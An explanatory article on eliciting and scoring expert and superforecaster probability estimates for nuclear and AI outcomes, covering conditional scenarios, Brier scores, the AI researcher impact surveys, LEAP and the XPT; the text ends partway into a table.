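# Estimating the probability that advanced technology turns out well: expert judgment, policy scenarios and long-range accuracy

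## What these estimates are and what they are for

Researchers now ask specialists, and practiced forecasters from outside the field, to estimate the probability that an advanced technology will turn out well. They may ask how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will leave humanity better off several decades from now, or how likely a particular disaster is along the way. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number. Many exercises ask for the same probability more than once, under different assumptions about policy effort, meaning how much governments, companies or researchers do to steer the technology or reduce its risks.

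Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear-policy specialists for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5%. They then asked how the risk would change if governments adopted six policies together. These included a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a round of "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident or mistake. The median expert thought the package would halve the risk, which would lower the 5% estimate to 2.5%.

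A foreign ministry could use that gap to weigh the package's benefit against its cost. Taking 2.5 percentage points off the probability of an event that kills at least 10 million people saves at least 250,000 lives in expectation. The ministry could also compare the policies, which it couldn't do with the 5% alone. The median expert expected the crisis network to cut the risk by 25% and the reviews by 20%. Williams and colleagues also asked how far $500 million of funding would raise the chance of adoption, and the median rose from 15% to 25% for the network and from 15% to 30% for the reviews. Multiplying each increase by the expected cut in risk suggests that the money would remove 2.5% of the total risk if spent on the network and 3% if spent on the reviews. Multiplying medians is crude, though, and the difference is too small to show which policy is the better use of the money.

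*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is part of the reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. A decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute and a co-author of the nuclear survey, similarly said at a June 2026 panel that researchers tend to start from the academic literature and would do better to start from the questions policymakers have (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

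### Probability where there is no frequency

An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 0.3% a year by counting fires in thousands of similar houses. Nobody can count nuclear catastrophes across thousands of similar worlds, so a 5% chance of one by 2045 is a degree of belief. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects something, from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). Under one definition, based on betting, someone whose degree of belief is 5% would regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs.

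Degrees of belief count as probabilities only if they are consistent with one another. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% each year and treats the years as independent. That person must put the chance of at least one war in a century at 63.4%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634. Answering 1% for the century as well would be a mistake whether or not a war occurs.

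The main reason to give a number, even when the evidence is this thin, is that people interpret verbal probabilities differently. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the probability of success at 30% and described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean favorable odds. Williams and colleagues, who retell the story, also cite a 2018 survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

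The usual criticism of a figure like 5% is that it looks more certain than it is. Williams and colleagues accept this, and advise experts to say how confident they are and how they reached the estimate. They also cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, who took precise forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament and grouped them into broader ranges resembling verbal categories. This made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the original precision was informative. The tournament evidence does not show whether the difference between 4% and 6% is informative for an event in 2045.

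### Conditions, scenarios and respondents

To give an unconditional probability, a forecaster assumes no particular scenario and weights each possible course of policy by how likely it is. The experts' 5% was unconditional, so it already allowed for some chance that governments would adopt a few of the six policies.

A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that a stated condition holds. If each possible future is weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is, the conditional probability is the outcome's share of the total weight of the futures in which the condition holds. In symbols, P(outcome | condition) = P(outcome and condition) / P(condition). Williams and colleagues asked for something narrower. They told participants to count only what the policies would cause, and to ignore what their adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. The answer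 is therefore an interventional probability, which is the probability of the outcome if someone imposed the policy, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it.

The condition is usually a scenario, a description of the world that the forecaster must assume is true. It can specify the state of the technology, the policy, or both. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they assumed the same capability and two safeguards: AI companies harden their models against users' attempts to get around restrictions, and the law requires firms that sell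 synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Only the safeguards differ between the last two scenarios, so the drop shows that these experts expect them to remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by the AI capability.

Other pairs of estimates look similar but compare rates of AI progress instead of policies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the June 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates don't show how much a safety law would help at either pace.

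Comparing policy scenarios also requires estimates of the same outcome. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown of AI development. On the present course, he thinks it more likely than not that humans lose control of AI. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not give the value of the slowdown, because losing control of AI and total catastrophe are different outcomes.

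Who gives an estimate matters as much as what the question assumes. "Expert" has no standard definition. Williams and colleagues required at least five years of work on matters bearing on nuclear weapons policy, or two years plus a graduate degree in a related subject. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. A superforecaster is a generalist with a documented record of very accurate short-range forecasts. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that closed within one to six months.

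The 41 superforecasters in the nuclear survey gave a median of 1%, a fifth of the experts' figure. That gap is wider than the one between adopting all six policies and adopting none in particular. Yet the superforecasters thought the package would cut the risk by 42%, close to the experts' estimate of half. The two groups disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about the proportion of it that policy could remove. Their agreement on that proportion is useful to a government choosing among risk-reduction measures, but someone weighing nuclear risk against quite different problems still needs to know how large the risk is.

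### Scoring a forecast

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some authors, as in *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast.)

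The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, stating 70% would cost 0.42 on average by the forecaster's own lights, and stating 100% would cost only 0.30. Exaggeration would pay. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

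The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.25 if they state 90%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when only a person's true belief gives the best expected score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this rule in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with being the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs.

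A good average score takes two skills. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% probability happen. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. The second skill, called discrimination or resolution, is telling likely events from unlikely ones.

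Two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 20 turn out yes. The first answers 20% every time, so is perfectly calibrated, and has an average Brier score of 0.16. The second answers 80% on 20 of the questions, 16 of which turn out yes, and 5% on the other 80, 4 of which turn out yes. The second is just as well calibrated but has a better average score of 0.07. *Calibration in Context* gives the general formula, in which the average score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. Here miscalibration is zero and uncertainty is 0.16 for both forecasters, so the second scores better because of discrimination, which is 0.09.

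### From a question to an estimate

Every estimate of this kind takes four steps: defining the outcome, eliciting the numbers, conditioning them on scenarios, and combining them. Its makers sometimes take one or two of these steps without saying so.

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI will turn out well. Its researchers define the outcome as "in 2050, most people are better off than they would have been without advanced AI". They recruit two experts, Ortiz and Lund, and elicit a probability from each under two scenarios. With low effort, governments add nothing to the rules already in force; with high effort, the major powers license and inspect the largest AI projects. The researchers average the two experts' answers for each scenario (a simple form of pooling), then take a weighted average across the scenarios, giving high effort a 25% chance.

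| | Low effort | High effort | Difference | Both scenarios, weighted 75:25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 55% |
| Lund | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 81% |
| Average | 65% | 77% | 12 points | 68% |

The 12 points are more useful to the government that commissioned the work than the 68%, which is the figure a newspaper would probably print. The government might also want to find out why Ortiz and Lund differ so much about the 12 points.

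### Why the task is hard

However well researchers carry out the steps, the answers arrive decades later, so few long-range track records exist. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders that people had made in 1988 and 1997. The questions became fully resolvable only in 2022, except for some of the 1997 questions, on nuclear war, which stay open until 2097. For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved forecasts to check, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. When an event is rare, a single outcome also hardly shows who understood the risk better. If 2045 comes without a nuclear catastrophe, the experts' 5% will score 0.0025 and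 the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.0001.

By 2045 the nuclear-armed states will either have adopted the six policies or not, and nobody will be able to check the forecast for the case that didn't happen. The difference between the two cases, which is what a government most wants to know, therefore can't be observed.

Forecasts may also change the policy. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a planning target, which made it partly self-fulfilling. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance and an alarmed government prevents it, the forecast scores a poor 0.36, even if the chance would have been exactly 60% had nobody listened.

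## What counts as a good outcome

Ortiz and Lund, the two experts in the worked example, estimated the chance that "in 2050, most people are better off than they would have been without advanced AI". This wording specifies the comparison (a 2050 without advanced AI), the people who count (the majority of those alive) and the period (a single year). Changing any of these can greatly change the probability, even if both experts still expect the same events.

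An outcome is net positive if, after counting harms against benefits, it is better than a stated point of comparison. An exact definition also specifies a group and a period. Let V be the value of what happens to that group over that period, and V₀ the value of the comparison. The outcome is net positive if D = V − V₀ is above zero, and the probability of a net-positive outcome is P(D > 0).

### Compared with what, and over what period

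The easiest comparison is with today. Statisticians can measure today's incomes and lifespans, so in 2050 they could check whether people had become better off. But this comparison also credits the technology with everything else that happens in the meantime. Suppose average income is 100 today and would reach 150 in 25 years without AI, growing about 1.6% a year. With AI it reaches only 130, because the technology destabilizes several large economies. Compared with today, this counts as a good outcome because income has risen by 30, even though it is 20 lower than it would have been without AI.

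The second comparison, with a world that lacks the technology, is closer to what most people mean by "impact". It requires a separate forecast of that world, and nobody will ever be able to check it. Forecasters may also imagine different versions of that world, such as one where advanced AI is permanently banned and one where it is delayed by a few decades. A forecaster who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic without AI, and thinks AI would help prevent it, will count more outcomes with AI as good than a forecaster who expects neither disaster.

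Compared with the best achievable future, D is never above zero, so the probability of a net-positive outcome is zero by construction. This comparison is still useful for measuring a shortfall. If good policy could have raised average income to 300, an average income of 130 is a shortfall of 170. Someone can consistently believe that AI will leave people better off than they are today and that most of its potential will be wasted.

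The period a forecast covers can also change whether an outcome counts as good. A technology might put one generation out of work and make its grandchildren rich, or bring decades of better medicine before a catastrophe. A 20-year forecast would include only the losses in the first case and only the gains in the second.

### Three hard cases

If a technology painlessly ended all life, "most people alive in 2050 are better off" would have no clear meaning, because nobody would be alive, and "nobody alive in 2050 is worse off" would be true. Less extreme cases raise the same problem. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and the survivors went on to live longer and richer lives, most people alive in 2050 would be better off. The obvious fix is to count everyone alive at the start, so that their deaths count as harms.

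That repair does not settle how bad the empty universe is. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people who exist or will exist anyway, and extinction deprives about eight billion people of the rest of their lives. On the total view, value adds up across everyone who ever lives, so the loss also includes the lives of all later generations. A few philosophers think suffering outweighs happiness, and they might rate an empty universe above today's world. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every physical fact about this future and still disagree about the sign of D.

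Suppose average lifespan rises from 80 to 90 while people still rate their life satisfaction at 6 out of 10. A survey in any given year would show no gain, but the sum of a person's yearly ratings over a lifetime would rise from 480 to 540. Adding up ratings requires the strong assumption that a life at 6 is worth twice a life at 3. The ratings may also be unreliable. If people judge their lives against their neighbors' lives, scores may stay flat when everyone's health improves, even though hardly anyone would choose to go back to how things were.

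In the last case, one member of a community of ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 1 each. The net gain is 91, but nine people in ten are worse off, so this outcome passes a test based on totals and fails Ortiz and Lund's. If the winner gave each of the others 2, everyone would be better off, and the winner would still keep 82. Whether that transfer happens depends on taxes and politics. A forecaster who counts how many people are better off should therefore care more about future redistribution than one who adds up gains.

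### The five-category question

Surveys of AI researchers leave most of these choices to the respondent. The question they use goes back to a 2012–13 survey by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, will exist at some point. They then asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad ("existential catastrophe").

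"Humanity" may or may not include people not yet born, and "the long run" has no date. "Impact" suggests a comparison with a world without such machines, but a respondent could easily take "neutral" to mean no better than today. Respondents also have to assume that the machines exist but are given no particular policy to assume, so each has to average over whatever governments and companies might do.

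Of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom invited to their survey, 170 replied, and their answers varied widely by group. Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 24% on average, compared with 8% among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used the question in a 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The researchers defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, with 524 participants. Its results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors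 on the Future of AI*, where Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey of the series.

| Long-run impact on humanity | 2012–13 (means) | 2016 (medians) | 2019 (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| Sum | 100% | 80% | 75% |

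The largest survey took place in October 2023, and its journal version came out in October 2025. All 2,778 participants had published in leading AI venues, and 2,704 of them answered this question. Many seem to take seriously the kind of outcome they consider less likely. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33), gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

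Respondents seem to have understood "extremely bad" as something close to extinction. The same survey included three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, each given to a random subset of participants. The median answers were 5% or 10%, close to the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes in the five-category question.

Estimates still depend heavily on who answers. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different group, three-quarters of whom put it above 10%. Epoch AI characterizes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040. That outlook is common in AI safety and much rarer among conference authors in general.

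The 2023 survey appears to be the latest in the series with published results. The research group behind it ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The published answers predate three years of very fast progress in AI, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

### Why the medians don't add up

The 2016 medians for the five categories were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%, which sum to 80%. The categories cover every possibility, so each person's probabilities must sum to 100%, and no respondent can have held this exact set of beliefs. The total is 20 points short because each median was calculated separately, not because respondents were expressing doubt or allowing for a sixth outcome.

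Median probabilities may not sum to 100%, even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The first gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the second 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. The median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%. The means are 33⅓% each and sum to 100%, as means always do when each person's answers sum to 100%.

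To find the probability that the typical researcher gave a good outcome in 2016, an analyst would have to add each person's two "good" answers and then take the median of the totals. Adding the first two medians instead gives 45%, which may differ from that figure. Dividing every median by 0.8 makes them sum to 100% but doesn't solve this problem. The 68% from 2023 avoids it because it comes from comparing the good and bad probabilities within each person's answer.

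The median can also stay the same when respondents' answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean has the opposite weakness, since a few very high answers can raise it. The median for extremely good outcomes did change, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

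### Likely to be good, and still a bad bet

P(D > 0) does not measure how large D is. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 95% chance to a modest gain, worth +1, and a 5% chance to extinction, worth −100. The probability of a net-positive outcome is 95%, but the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. With these probabilities, the expected value is negative whenever extinction is more than 19 times as bad as the gain is good.

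The same calculation works on real answers, as long as they are means. If everyone agrees on the value of each outcome, the average of their expected values equals the expected value of their average probabilities. (Medians have no such property.) The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave the five categories 20, 40, 19, 13 and 8% on average. They thought a good outcome nearly three times as likely as a bad one. Now give an extremely good outcome a value of +10, a good one +1, a neutral one 0, a bad one −1 and an extremely bad one −L. The expected value is

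0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 1 − 0.13 × 1 − 0.08 × L = 2.27 − 0.08L.

If a catastrophe is as far below neutral as an extremely good outcome is above it, L is 10 and the expected value is +1.47. The expected value turns negative once L exceeds about 28, or 2.8 times the value of an extremely good outcome.

None of the surveys asked researchers for anything like L, and the empty universe shows how far apart their answers might be. The total view makes extinction enormously bad, but it can also make an extremely good outcome enormously good, if that outcome means a long and flourishing future that would not otherwise have happened. Only the ratio of the two matters here. So the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones in 2023 were not saying that building the machines is worth the risk. Someone who does think so might still prefer to build them more slowly, because that is a different comparison.

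### Forecasting indicators instead

Another approach is to forecast quantities that statistical agencies measure and leave for later the judgment of whether the outcome is good. The tenth wave of LEAP, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, did this for the possible benefits of AI. Panelists gave forecasts under different assumptions about AI capabilities in 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios for the first wave in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best human minds.

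Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The rapid scenario therefore has 2 million fewer deaths a year than 2023 and 1.15 million fewer than the slow scenario. The smaller figure is the better guide to what faster AI would add, though it may still be too high. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because weak health systems and poverty keep the death toll high.

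The experts expect US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. They expect little change in life satisfaction in either case. The world average was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, most of the median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, and no group's median is above 6.1 in any scenario. These forecasts are therefore close to the second hard case, in which people live longer but are no more satisfied.

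One reason they gave was that the score had barely changed after the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic or the recent inflation. Some panelists also expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or AI to leave people without a sense of purpose. The score's stability is also a reason to be cautious about the indicator. If a pandemic that killed millions barely changed the score, an unchanged score in 2040 would be weak evidence that AI had not helped people, or that it had not harmed them.

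With rapid progress, growth is forecast to accelerate more in countries that are already rich, which hold a minority of the world's people, than in poorer ones. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by about 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025 but roughly the same as in the 2000s. Some panelists thought AI and robotics would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and so close off the route by which poorer ones have developed. Both forecasts are highly uncertain, and the median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

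Panelists also estimated how much American chatbot users would require, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median estimate was $450 for 2026, and it rose to $1,500 for 2030 with rapid progress. Several panelists pointed out that a minority of heavy users dominates this average. If four out of five users would accept $50 and the other would insist on $2,050, the average is $450. A high price might also reflect dependence. Someone whose colleagues all use AI may need a large payment to go without it, even if the whole office was happier before adopting it.

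Indicators have a great advantage over the five categories because people can eventually score the forecasts against published figures, such as the number of malaria deaths in 2050. No agency will ever publish whether AI was "on balance good". But someone must still decide how to weigh a million fewer deaths against no increase in life satisfaction, and the choice of indicators can largely determine the answer in advance.

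A list of benefits can also miss a catastrophe. If humanity went extinct, malaria deaths would fall to zero, which is the best possible score. Median forecasts make this worse because they don't reflect unlikely disasters. In its previous survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Someone who gave such a catastrophe a one-in-ten chance could still honestly forecast a median life expectancy of 95, since the median would be about the same whether life expectancy in the catastrophic futures was 60 or 20.

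### The size of an impact and its sign

LEAP also has a question about AI's overall impact, but the answers can't show whether panelists expect that impact to be good. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, a roughly logarithmic ranking of technologies by impact, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver modeled on the earthquake scale. Panelists divide their probability for 2040 among six levels. Level 5 is a commercially successful product, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers. Level 7 includes credit cards and social media, Level 8 includes electricity, and Level 9 includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, like the rise of humans.

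The question refers to "net impact", but each level describes only the size of the impact. An AI that cured all disease and one that killed everyone would both belong at Level 10. Murphy and colleagues also told panelists that nobody would ever resolve the question, because it is inherently subjective.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated this question from the first wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Both groups had come to expect AI to matter more, but the rise doesn't show whether they had grown more hopeful or more frightened, because either change would have moved their answers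 up the scale.

The same wave also included a question on whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Among experts, 57.5% predicted a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect a benefit, though they expected a slightly smaller impact on the Richter scale.

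These percentages are the shares of people who gave each answer, not probabilities. If every expert thought a positive impact was 60% likely, all of them might choose "positive", and the published figure would be 100%. The answers also don't show how each expert weighed benefits against harms. Most experts (72.7%) thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but nearly as many (68.4%) thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

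Other surveys have found quite different levels of optimism. When Pew Research Center asked about the same country and period, 56% of AI experts and only 17% of the public expected a positive impact. A third of the public chose "equally positive and negative". LEAP's public sample comes from people who had taken an active part in earlier forecasting studies, which may explain some of the gap between Pew's 17% and LEAP's 42%. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found favorable views of AI's long-term impact among 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public. Specialists were more favorable than the public in all three surveys, so that difference looks fairly dependable. The level of optimism in either group does not look dependable, since the public's figure ranges from 10% to 42%.

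## How the numbers are drawn out of people

Surveys of public optimism about AI probably disagree partly because researchers recruited different people and asked them different questions. Researchers who ask people for a probability must decide whom to invite, how to word the question, what scale to offer, what background information to give, and whether to let respondents discuss the question and revise their answers. Some of these choices have changed estimates far more than any policy that forecasters were told to assume.

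### Who is invited and who answers

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute listed about 4,000 specialists, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, fewer than one for every ten names on the lists. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters $83, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

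A low response rate makes a sample unrepresentative if the people who answer differ from those who don't, as they did in LEAP's case. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded.

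Reweighting can correct for this. If each respondent with ties to effective altruism counts as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.2 (86/72), each group's influence matches its share of the invitation list. LEAP adjusts for several characteristics at once, and doing so hardly changed the overall results. This suggests that the extra respondents with ties to effective altruism didn't skew the results much, but weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. If the people most excited or alarmed by AI are the most likely to reply in every group, they will still be overrepresented after the adjustment.

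The institute's earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, had a stronger skew. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). One reader suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing the personalities of those who stayed and those who left.

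### Wording, scale and background

Two questions that seem to mean almost the same thing can get very different answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated when machines would beat human workers at every task, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence, and others estimated when machines would beat human workers at every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Yet the combined forecast reached 50% for occupations 69 years later than for tasks, so at most one of those dates can be a good guide to what AI researchers expect.

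Careful drafting reduces such problems but does not eliminate them. Murphy and colleagues had to drop an extensively vetted LEAP question about AI tools in American schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

People usually give a single percentage for a yes-or-no event and several percentiles for a quantity, often the 10th, 50th and 90th. LEAP uses the 25th, 50th and 75th. One of its questions asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gave these three answers would see a one-in-four chance that the share would be 9% or less and a one-in-four chance that it would be more than 28%. For a calibrated forecaster, the true value falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles about half the time, and between the 10th and 90th about four-fifths of the time.

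Percentiles need a different scoring rule from the Brier score. For a 25th percentile, LEAP's rule penalizes an overestimate three times as much as an underestimate of the same size, for example 0.75 per point compared with 0.25. Raising the forecast by one point then adds 0.75 to the penalty if the truth is below the forecast and subtracts 0.25 if it is above. These changes cancel out on average when the truth has a 25% chance of being below the forecast, since 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving their true 25th percentile.

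For very unlikely events, people's estimates may differ greatly depending on whether they answer in percentages or odds. A survey of the public that accompanied the XPT asked about human extinction both ways. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds ("1 in X") and saw different examples of known probabilities, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

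People may have been anchoring, which means shifting their answers toward a number they have just seen. Percentages call to mind the range from 1 to 99, while odds call to mind lotteries and lightning strikes. A person who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. Because the scale and the examples changed together, nobody can tell how much each affected the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, with percentages and odds each paired with common and rare examples.

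Experts may be less susceptible than the public. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the XPT's experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still cut an estimate from 3% to about 0.004%. Ezra Karger of the institute says in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Estimates near the middle of the scale are probably safer, since people read "1 in 2" and "50%" in much the same way.

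Background material can also anchor forecasts. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a working paper. A later version revised it to roughly 4.1%. A panelist who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 18% with the old figure and 37% with the new one, while a panelist who thought directly about offices in 2030 might have given the same answer either way. Nobody was shown the corrected figure before answering, so the size of the effect is unknown.

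The XPT's reading material on AI included seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. This list may have anchored the AI experts, whose median for extinction by 2100 ended up at 3%. At most, though, it could have influenced people who already found such numbers credible, because the superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%.

### Small risks over long periods

People tend to underestimate how fast a small yearly risk accumulates, as in the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

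1 − (1 − f)^T.

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Someone who starts from "1% a year" and adjusts upward by feel is likely to stop well short of the 63.4% it implies over a century. Some forecasters hardly adjust for time at all. One XPT participant recalled others who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

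A simple remedy is to convert an answer to another period and ask whether the person still believes it. The nuclear specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2045. If the risk is constant over those roughly 21 years, it is 0.24% a year, or 22% over a century. A specialist who finds 22% absurd should either lower the 5% or have a reason to expect the risk to fall after 2045. The conversion can't be used to decide between these because it assumes a constant risk.

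### Discussion and revision

Most surveys record what people believe when they sit down to answer, but participants in the XPT had months to argue before their forecasts were final. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then moved into mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

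The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for 2100 were:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
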